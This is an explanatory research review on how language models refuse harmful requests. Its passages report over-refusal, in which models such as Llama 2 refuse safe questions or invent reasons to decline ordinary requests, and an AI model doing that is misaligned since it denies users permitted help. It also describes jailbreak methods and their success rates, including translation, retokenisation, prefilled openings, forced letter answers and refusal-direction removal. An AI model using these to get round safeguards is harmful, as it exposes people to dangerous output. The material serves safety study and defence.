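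Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested smaller open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B) more systematically. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless counterpart and altered both in four ways across 18 languages: translating them plainly, translating only the words that differ between the two, writing the translation in another script, and translating back and forth to make the text sound machine-made.

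With plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of requests in widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese, but at least 97% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. With a change of script, Llama failed to refuse 99% of requests in romanised Korean and 97% in romanised Chinese, while Aya and Qwen refused every request in French written in Cyrillic letters. The number of speakers or web pages a language has is therefore a poor guide to how well refusal works in it.

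These figures probably overstate the harm. Ifebi and colleagues counted every non-refusal as a success, so a confused answer in poor Yoruba counted the same as useful instructions. Their filter for incoherent text checked a response's language and length but not whether it made sense. Romanised Chinese without tone marks is also ambiguous, so some requests may have lost part of their meaning.

The team then used linear probes to examine the models' activations. For Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, even in conditions where the models often complied. But the activations did not reach far enough along the English refusal direction (the average difference between the activations of refused and answered prompts) to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the late layers, so the harm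 representation had largely disappeared there. Ifebi and colleagues describe the refusal mechanism as intact but untriggered. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not push the activations back along the refusal direction to see whether refusals returned.

### The same text in different tokens

That experiment has been run in a purer form, where the text of the request does not change. A tokeniser normally splits text in one standard way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, "river" can also be split into "riv" and "er". Every version decodes to exactly the same bytes. Models see almost none of these alternatives in training, yet they can usually read them.

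In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) first measured how much a single split changes the predictions of a base model, OLMo-2-7B. Across 526 possible splits in twenty harmless sentences, the median split made the expected continuation about 10% less probable, and 39% of splits made it more probable. Splitting "river" in one sentence made the continuation 56 times less probable. A search program can look for the few splits that have the largest effect.

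The aligned version of OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe responses to 200 harmful requests when they were split into tokens in the standard way. When the requests were split at random in ways that added 21 to 40 tokens, 23% of attempts produced an unsafe response. AdvTok, a program that searches for splits that make compliance more likely, succeeded on 40% of the requests. Such attacks require control over the token IDs that enter the model, which users of most chat services do not have. They are useful for research because the text stays the same, so a change in meaning cannot explain the change in behaviour.

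The team trained two linear probes on prompts in standard tokens to see what the splits did inside the model. The refusal probe separated harmful from harmless prompts at the last token before the response. The topic probe sorted harmful prompts into six subjects. The table gives their accuracy on 63 held-out harmful prompts.

| Tokens | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 76% |
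| Random splits, as deep as the attack's | 60% | 57% |
| Splits found by AdvTok | 32% | 59% |

Random splitting damaged both signals. The search then drove the refusal signal down much further and left the topic signal where it was. Under attack the model still largely registered what a prompt was about, but the signal that normally goes with refusal was missing. (The probe learned from harmful and harmless prompts, not from refusals as such. Wolf and colleagues call it a refusal probe because earlier work located refusal at that position.)

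The team took the 80 attacked prompts that had drawn unsafe responses and restored the missing signal by adding a refusal direction to the model's activations as it wrote. The model then refused 79% of the prompts, and unsafe responses fell to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same size left 93% unsafe. So the later stages of refusal still worked but had not received their input, as Ifebi and colleagues had inferred for languages. The method is too indiscriminate to serve as a defence, since it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

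### Training a model to ignore the split

A better remedy would be to teach the model that the split does not matter. One worry is that strange tokens in training will spoil the model's predictions. Wolf and colleagues prove that this need not happen if only the prompt is split in unusual ways. Let $Z$ be the text of a prompt, $s$ a random way of splitting it, $X$ the text that follows, and $c(X)$ the standard tokens for that text. The average training loss is then

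$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(c(X)\mid s)\big] = H(X\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(c(X)\mid X,s)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the continuation that remains once the prompt is known, which no model can remove. The second is the distance between the true distribution of continuations, $\mu$, and the model's predictions. The third is a penalty for assigning probability to non-standard tokenizations of the continuation. A good enough model can bring the last two to zero, so the lowest possible loss is $H(X\mid Z)$, as in ordinary training. This is because the split depends only on the prompt's text and carries no further information about what comes next, so the right prediction is the same for every split.

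Splitting the continuation, unlike splitting the prompt, makes the model guess the splits. If a word has two equally likely forms, even a perfect model's loss rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, for that word. The model also learns to write non-standard tokens, and one trained this way did so 42% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for models trained on split prompts alone.

Wolf and colleagues based their remedy, consistency training, on this result. A frozen copy of the model receives a prompt in standard tokens, and a second copy receives the same prompt split into tokens at random. Training moves the second copy's output probabilities or activations closer to those of the first. This requires no labels for which prompts to refuse, because the model learns to extend behaviour it already has.

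Consistency training gave OLMo-2-7B little protection against AdvTok unless the training mixture included harmful prompts. Training on harmless prompts alone lowered the attack's success rate only from 40.0% to 31.5%, while adding harmful prompts lowered it to 2.0%. A control trained on harmful and harmless prompts in standard tokens reached 32.5%, so practice with split tokens on harmless text gave almost no extra protection. That practice taught the model to read split tokens much better without teaching it to refuse harmful requests written in them. It removed about three quarters of the final-layer distance between split and standard versions of harmful prompts, but the refusal probe still detected only 33% of attacked prompts, compared with 92% after training on the mixture.

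The next table shows results for three model families. BEAST adds a suffix to the request, a type of attack that consistency training never covered. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The OLMo attack rates come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from those above. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Model and what training matched | AdvTok success | BEAST success | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
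|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, before training | 40.0% | 65.5% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| Output probabilities | 2.8% | 81.6% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Activations, last prompt token | 3.2% | 45.5% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Activations, prompt end and answer | 4.0% | 74.5% | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 32.0% | 41.0% | 57.5% | 75.9% | 69.3% |
| Output probabilities | 0.5% | 22.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
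| Activations, last prompt token | 1.5% | 17.0% | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Activations, prompt end and answer | 0.5% | 29.5% | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, before training | 38.5% | 46.5% | 53.2% | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| Output probabilities | 9.5% | 73.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Activations, last prompt token | 4.0% | 24.5% | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Activations, prompt end and answer | 9.5% | 76.0% | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

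Every version reduced AdvTok's success, but only the one that matched activations at the last prompt token also reduced BEAST's success on all three models. That version lowered Gemma's mathematics score by more than half. The proof above concerns the best model that training could in principle reach, and a short run on a small model can end up far from it. The attack success rates are probably somewhat too high. In an earlier round, a person checked 56 responses that the automatic judge had marked unsafe and found only 39 of them harmful. An error of that size cannot explain the drop under AdvTok.

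Some of the robustness did spread to misspellings, which the training had not included. Eight random letter substitutions, which amount to bad typing, raised OLMo's rate of unsafe responses from zero to 19.5%. After consistency training on the mixture, whether applied to output probabilities or to activations at the last prompt token, the rate was at most 1%. After training on harmless prompts alone, it was 26.5%.

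### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a safe request because it resembles an unsafe one, shows the same dependence on wording. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and others mention violence in a video game, ask for a definition or concern a historical event. Another 200 questions change a few words to make the request unsafe, so that a model cannot score well by answering everything.

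The team labelled the responses by hand. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 22%. It refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe contexts such as games, often while acknowledging the context. In some partial refusals, the model declined a literal reading of the question and then answered the intended one, for instance by condemning harmful activities before suggesting ways to kill time at an airport. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 refused 6%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues attribute the pattern to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases.

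Refusal rates on the same questions are now fairly low, at least for small open models. Wolf and colleagues measured rates of 6% to 7% for OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B before consistency training. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the hand-labelled ones from 2023. Developers have also had three years to train on questions like these, so models that do well on XSTest may still refuse other harmless requests. Over-refusal can also return when developers train a model to fix a different problem. Consistency training raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 6% to between 11% and 19%, depending on the version.

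Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how much individual words contribute to refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, they added one unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 prompts that eight models had all answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. This may be partly because the extra word changed the request. In a related test, almost all the refusals treated the word as part of what the user wanted. Their other experiment avoided this problem by taking harmless prompts that a model had refused and replacing one influential word with a synonym that kept the meaning. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

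Zhang and colleagues then ranked about 71,600 words for one model, Qwen3.5-4B, by how far each moved the activations along a direction associated with refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime were at one end, and words for literary style, such as "whimsical", were at the other. The ranking predicted behaviour on prompts and words not used to build it, with refusals falling by 17 points at the literary extreme and rising by 37 at the other. The ranking would have been hard to guess, since the researchers had picked 24 words they expected to reassure a model, including educational and professional terms, and no group of them clearly lowered refusal. Rankings also differed between models, so a list of trigger words for one is only a rough guide to another.

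The harmful examples that developers use for tuning may be part of the cause. These requests also contain ordinary wording, which a model can learn to associate with refusal along with the harmful content. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolates the ordinary wording by removing the explicitly harmful words from training examples. In the models it examined, the internal representations of harmless prompts that the model refused were closer to those of the remaining wording than were those of harmless prompts it answered. The responses in the tuning data also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock refusal statement from the explanation that follows it, and finds that the statement adds considerably to false refusals. Even a formulaic opening with no words of refusal can make a model more sensitive to surface cues.

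Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and alarming vocabulary separately and found that harm was the main cause of refusal, while vocabulary was a real but secondary cause.

### Why shallow tuning does not explain it

The shallow safety alignment hypothesis is about the positions in a response where tuning has changed the model's probabilities, not about which prompts trigger the change. A model whose tuning affected only the first token could still refuse a request in every tense, language and tokenisation. Another model might be able to break off a harmful answer at any point, but only if the request was in plain English. Finding that refusal depends on wording is therefore not evidence that it is shallow.

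The retokenisation experiments illustrate the separation, because the refusal signal was already weak at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the attack did not specify any part of the response. Deeper tuning might still have limited the damage by giving the model later chances to stop, so the two weaknesses can add to each other. Over-refusal fits the hypothesis even less well, since a shallow safeguard would not explain why a model refuses a question about a can of coke.

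Competing objectives are a partial exception, because an instruction to begin with an agreeable sentence is part of the prompt but, like prefilling, works through the first words of the response.

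## Safety tuning that changes mainly the first few tokens (2023 onward)

An aligned model usually begins a refusal with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The shallow safety alignment hypothesis holds that safety tuning mainly produces these openings. It grew out of a claim about tuning in general.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use when it talks to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, three quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without any preference tuning. Human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than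 those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, in 65%.

A strong base model evidently needs little further training to write answers that people like. This result is weaker evidence about where the model's knowledge comes from, because the graders judged presentation as well as content. Refusal was harder to teach with so few examples. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

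Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared aligned models with their base models token by token to see what tuning changes. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most likely token. At each position they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and one of its top three at 92.2%. Many of the remaining tokens set style or structure, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", and others belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried facts.

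The two models' token choices also became more similar as the response went on. From about the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five. Lin and colleagues concluded that prompting might replace much of the tuning. With a system prompt and three worked examples, a method they called URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their tuned counterparts.

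The percentages make the models look more alike than they are in use, because at every position the base model is continuing text that the aligned model wrote. On its own, the base model might have started the response differently, and a few different tokens can decide what the rest of a response is about. If the 77.7% applied independently at each position, the base model would reproduce the first 20 tokens of a response 0.6% of the time.

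Neither study defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely, which made the broader hypothesis hard to refute. Critics, Lambert among them, argued that if an ability were already present, performance should level off after a little tuning, and on many tasks it does not. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the argument by restating the hypothesis as a claim about the length of computer programs. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as

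$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ when it can use the model. The program includes any training data, extra weights or prompts it needs, so all three ways of adapting a model can be compared on one scale. The hypothesis is then that pretraining makes this length small for many tasks that would otherwise need a long program.

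No procedure can compute the true minimum program size, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and on some of these tasks they got strong performance with programs as small as 151 kilobytes. Reaching the highest scores usually took megabytes or gigabytes with a model that had only been pretrained, and far less after post-training. Both camps can find support in these results, since pretraining makes the performance possible but post-training greatly reduces the size of the program needed to reach it.

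The tasks did not include refusal, and a short program need not affect only the first few tokens. For example, "stop if the text becomes harmful" is a short rule that could apply at any point in a response.

### A narrower claim about safety

In June 2024, Qi and colleagues applied the token-by-token comparison to safety. They define a model's safety alignment as shallow if tuning has changed the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, to produce a basic refusal. They contrast this with deep safety alignment, in which a model can recover after starting a harmful response.

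The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns what tuning adds to a model, while the narrower hypothesis, that safety tuning changes mainly the first few tokens, concerns where in a response the tuning acts. A model that learned from tuning to break off a harmful answer at any point, but gained no new knowledge, would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis even though its safety alignment was deep.

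A little arithmetic shows why shallow tuning can pass ordinary tests. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of the answer's first token times the probability of the rest once that token is in place:

$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001, and the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.9 once that token is present. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe. But if someone supplies the first token, the model completes the answer with a probability of 0.9.

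Now take a model that gives the first token a probability of 0.018 and the rest a probability of 0.05. The product is again 0.0009, but supplying the first token raises the risk only to 5%. A tester who sends prompts and counts harmful answers cannot tell these two models apart. (*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* is one of several later attempts to explain why training changes the early tokens most.)

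### Experiments on Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. GPT-4 scored each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as harmful.

The aligned models' refusals usually began with the same few words. Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To measure the effect of these openings alone, the team began the base models' responses with a refusal prefix and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful.

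| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions scored 0% and 2.1% without any supplied opening words. A few such words were therefore enough to make a model with no safety tuning look nearly as safe as one that had it. This happens because text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to give the instructions, and a base model's training data contains plenty of such text. The wording also matters, because "but I cannot" leaves fewer likely continuations than an apology does.

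This experiment shows that training could make a model refuse simply by raising the probability of a refusal prefix, since the base model would already tend to continue that prefix into a full refusal. To investigate whether training had actually worked this way, the team measured KL divergence at each token position.

The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They then fed these answers to the base and aligned models and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on.

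Lin and colleagues had already found that the predictions of base and aligned models converge over the course of a response, but mostly on ordinary requests, where agreement is not a problem. If a user has asked about dog breeds and the answer is half written, both models should continue it in much the same way. Harmful text is a better test because a model with deep safety tuning should be likely to break off a half-written harmful answer, so its predictions should differ sharply from the base model's.

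Qi and colleagues say that tuning spent most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens. The metaphor is a little loose, because the KL penalty in RLHF applies to responses written by the model being trained, and another model wrote the text measured here. The measurement does show that tuning changed how the aligned models would continue a harmful answer much less than it changed whether they would start one.

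In a third experiment, the team fixed the opening tokens of the harmful answers and let the aligned models write the rest. The rate of harmful output from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from near zero to 42% with five tokens fixed, 52% with ten, 56% with twenty and 57% with forty.

Most of the rise came from the first five tokens, as the hypothesis predicts. The curve then flattened, and even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, more than two fifths of the continuations did not receive the top harm score. The unaided base model had been harmful 68.6% of the time, so the aligned model may have retained some resistance deep into the response. Some continuations may also have been too vague or confused to score a 5. Describing Llama-2 as unprotected after the first few tokens would be an overstatement, and the definition requires only that tuning act mainly on those tokens.

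The hypothesis also gives a single explanation for several attacks that had seemed unrelated. GCG optimizes only for an agreeable opening, which is a much easier target than a whole harmful answer. Sampling many responses under varied settings makes unusual openings more common, and this was enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce harmful output on 55% of the HEx-PHI requests. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's early tokens most. In each case, the rest of the harmful answer tends to follow from the opening.

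### How far tuning moves the first token

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured the change at the first token directly. They took the highest logit among a list of refusal tokens, such as "Sorry" and "No", and subtracted the highest logit among a list of agreeable tokens, such as "Certainly" and "Here's". A positive gap means the top refusal token is more likely than the top agreeable one. They computed this gap for the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, using base and aligned versions of three small models and the same chat template for both versions.

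The gap was wider in the aligned model for 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests, depending on the model. A shift in the gap multiplies the odds between the two tokens by the exponential of that shift, which is listed in the last column of the table.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned | Mean shift | Odds of refusal token multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | +5.0 | 150 |
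| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | +11.4 | 89,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | +14.8 | +11.6 | 109,000 |

For the median request, the agreeable token was about 45 times as likely as the refusal token in the base version of Qwen, while the refusal token was about 4.5 times as likely as the agreeable one in the aligned version. In the other two base models, a refusal token was already slightly more likely. They would not necessarily have refused, since a word like "No" can begin many kinds of text.

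The first token was also a good predictor of the rest of the response. When the aligned models responded normally to the AdvBench requests, their first token was on the refusal list between 92.1% and 98.8% of the time. Most exceptions began with longer preambles such as "I'm sorry, but".

These figures extend the evidence to newer model families and show how large the change at the opening can be. They cannot show that the change is confined to the opening, because Li and Liu measured only one position. The models are also very small, and the smallest has a much narrower margin than the other two, so there is no obvious way to extrapolate to a model hundreds of times their size.

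### Forcing a one-letter answer

Some prompts leave no room for a refusal prefix. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied one such case using WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the questions in the usual format, with four options and an instruction to reply with one letter. They also asked each question without the options, ten times for Llama and eight times for Qwen.

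On open-ended questions, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. In the multiple-choice format, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended runs. Llama also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it had never refused, so it had the knowledge to answer them.

The instruction to answer with a letter mattered more than the options. The team took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused when asked openly but answered correctly in the multiple-choice format. They tracked the probability that its response would begin with "I", the first token of 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other responses. With the options present but no instruction to give a letter, that probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Telling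 the model that this was a multiple-choice question had much less effect. The result held for three wordings of the instruction, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

This is a clear case of what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. At first sight it also fits the shallow hypothesis well, because a safeguard that works through the opening words of a response can do little when the whole response is a single letter.

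The measurements inside the model complicate that reading. In open questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about the eleventh of Llama's 32 layers. With the letter instruction, this build-up never occurred, and the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18. So the instruction interfered with refusal while the model was still processing the prompt, rather than only blocking a refusal that was ready to come out. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between positions. Disabling ten of the heads that promote the answer letters raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling ten others chosen at random from the same layers did almost nothing. This is causal evidence that the letter and the refusal compete, but the edit restored only a small part of what the instruction had suppressed. In Qwen, the same edit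 did not bring refusal back.

The models' behaviour also has a more charitable explanation. Picking a letter from four given options usually reveals less than explaining a dangerous procedure, so a model could reasonably treat the two requests differently.

The finding affects how to interpret multiple-choice safety benchmarks. A WMDP score measures how much hazardous knowledge a model can retrieve. Two models with the same knowledge would get the same score even if one refused every open question on the subject and the other refused none. A high score does not mean that a model's safeguards have failed, and training that strengthens refusal could leave the score unchanged. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside the WMDP score. Their evidence comes from two eight-billion-parameter models, and the internal measurements for Qwen rest on a few dozen questions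 because it refused so rarely.

### Is safety tuning superficial in other ways?

"Superficial" can also refer to depth inside the network. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial in this sense. They froze every layer of a base Llama-2 model and adjusted only the final matrix, which converts activations into logits, training the adjustment to imitate the chat model's output probabilities. Because the earlier processing was unchanged, any gains came from converting the same activations into different word probabilities.

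| | Base | Base with adjusted matrix | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to AdvBench, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful responses to AdvBench, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

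The adjusted matrix recovered all of the safety gain but, on average, only 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. Some of the gain in mathematics came from the format of the answers. Like the chat model, the adjusted model began its answers with "To find" and worked in steps, but it still made addition errors that the chat model avoided.

The team also tracked KL divergence from the chat model across the response. The new matrix brought the divergence close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, where the base and chat models differed most, but left a larger share of the difference later in the response. This agrees with the idea that the early changes are simple, but it also means that tuning changed the later tokens in some way the matrix could not reproduce.

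The safety result is striking, but it does not show that safety tuning affects only the opening of a response, because the final matrix acts at every position. The matrix is also large, holding about 131 million numbers in Llama-2-7B. The team tested blunt AdvBench requests without any attack, so a score of zero does not show whether the refusals would survive a forced opening.

Because the earlier layers were frozen, the matrix could use only the information they already provided. It still learned to refuse harmful requests while answering mathematical ones. The base model's activations must therefore have distinguished the two before any safety tuning, at least for requests as obvious as these.

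Teaching a model to follow instructions can make it less safe. When Chen and colleagues tuned the 7B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 66% to 84%, presumably because it had become better at doing what it was asked. With URIAL, which puts three examples in the prompt, the rate was 7%.

### Newer models and other training methods

Llama-2 came out in 2023 and Gemma-7B in early 2024, and both are small by current standards. Qi and colleagues chose them because they thought their safety tuning was the closest among open models to that of the leading commercial systems. That was a fair choice in 2024, but developers have since changed their methods.

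Later studies suggest that the concentration on early tokens depends partly on the training procedure, not only on the training examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to restore refusals in versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose refusals had been removed. They trained every version on the same preference data. They report that presenting the examples in stages, from easy to hard, and updating the reference model between stages extended the safety tuning beyond the first few tokens.

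Training a model to reason before it answers can move the effect of safety tuning beyond the first few tokens. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model first assesses the conversation and then commits to a decision. The divergence between versions with and without safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

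High divergence from a base model can reflect a change in format rather than deeper safety. In *ShallowDefend*, the version without safety training also differed from the base model at every position, because both trained versions wrote in a new format. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers need a comparison model with the same format but without the safety examples. Qi and colleagues had no such model for Llama-2 or Gemma, so their measurements combine the effects of safety tuning with those of learning to be an assistant. Some of the divergence at the first few tokens probably comes from the difference between continuing a document and opening a reply.

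A model can also change internally without a visible change in its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the harm representation grows stronger as a harmful response continues, even when nothing in the text suggests that the model is about to stop. The signal is clearest at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A model may therefore still represent harm at positions where its next-token probabilities are close to the base model's. This is compatible with the shallow hypothesis, which concerns output probabilities, but "shallow" would not accurately describe all of the model's internal computation.

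In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban similarly argue that studies locating refusal in particular components support the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model. They also treat the early-token findings as results about the models and attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, not as proof that all aligned models share the same structure or as an explanation of every successful attack.

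Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that recent open-weight models of all sizes remain vulnerable to fixed openings. It is harder to tell whether the original explanation still holds, because the central measurement compares a model's output probabilities with those of its base version at each token. Developers of closed models do not normally release a base version, so outside researchers cannot repeat this measurement on most of the leading commercial systems.

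## Refusal as a direction in the model's activations (2024 onward)

Comparing output probabilities token by token shows where tuning changed a model's responses, but not what inside the model produces a refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that changing activations along one direction could switch refusal off or on in 13 chat models. Later studies have found more directions with the same effect, which raises the question of how many parts refusal has.

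### The difference in means

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the chat-template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the response. For a given layer and position, the candidate refusal vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

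where $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the list of activations for prompt $t$.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for the harmful prompts and (1, −1) for the harmless ones. Then $\mathbf{r}$ = (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the vector of length one in the same direction, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each of a prompt's two activations by the matching number in $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and adding the results gives the prompt's component along the direction. A new harmful prompt at (5, 2) has a component of 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6, and a new harmless prompt at (2, −1) has a component of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

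To remove the direction, an experimenter subtracts exactly that component:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

The harmful prompt moves to (2.24, −1.68), and its component becomes zero. The harmless prompt moves only slightly, to (1.76, −1.32). To add the direction, the experimenter uses $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$, which moves the harmless prompt to (5, 3) and gives it a component of 5.4, higher than the harmful average of 4.8.

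Subtracting the whole vector from every prompt would also lower the component, but it would move the harmless prompt to (−1, −5), far from both groups. Real models show the same difference. In Llama-3-8B, removal and subtraction both cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%, but subtraction raised the model's prediction loss on its own ordinary answers from 0.195 to 0.441, while removal raised it only to 0.213.

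### Two causal tests

Removing the component tests whether it is necessary for the model's refusals, while adding it tests whether it is sufficient to make the model refuse harmless requests when the rest of the model works as usual. A vector can pass one test and fail the other, because adding it may trigger refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and removing it may have no effect if a second mechanism takes over.

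The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each was tested on 100 new harmful requests with the direction removed and on 100 new harmless ones with it added. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, the share of responses that an automatic judge classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, often with an invented reason, as when Gemma-7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

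The models otherwise worked much as before. Scores on most benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point on average, although accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, so weaker safeguards could plausibly change a model's answers.

When the team restored the models' default system prompts, the direction was not always necessary for refusal. Without a system prompt, removing the direction gave a success rate of 80% on harmful requests to Llama-2-7B and 63% on Llama-2-70B. With the prompt, the rates were 23% and 4%. The prompt's text cannot fully explain the drop, because Llama-2's prompt hardly changed the rate for Qwen-7B. Something in Llama-2 could evidently still block harmful answers after the direction was removed, at least when a system prompt triggered it.

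### What the vector might represent

The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does when someone changes it. Arditi and colleagues say that it might equally stand for harm or danger, or for nothing with a simple name. Their models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so harm and refusal went together in the data, and averages alone could not separate them. (Later experiments pull the two signals apart.)

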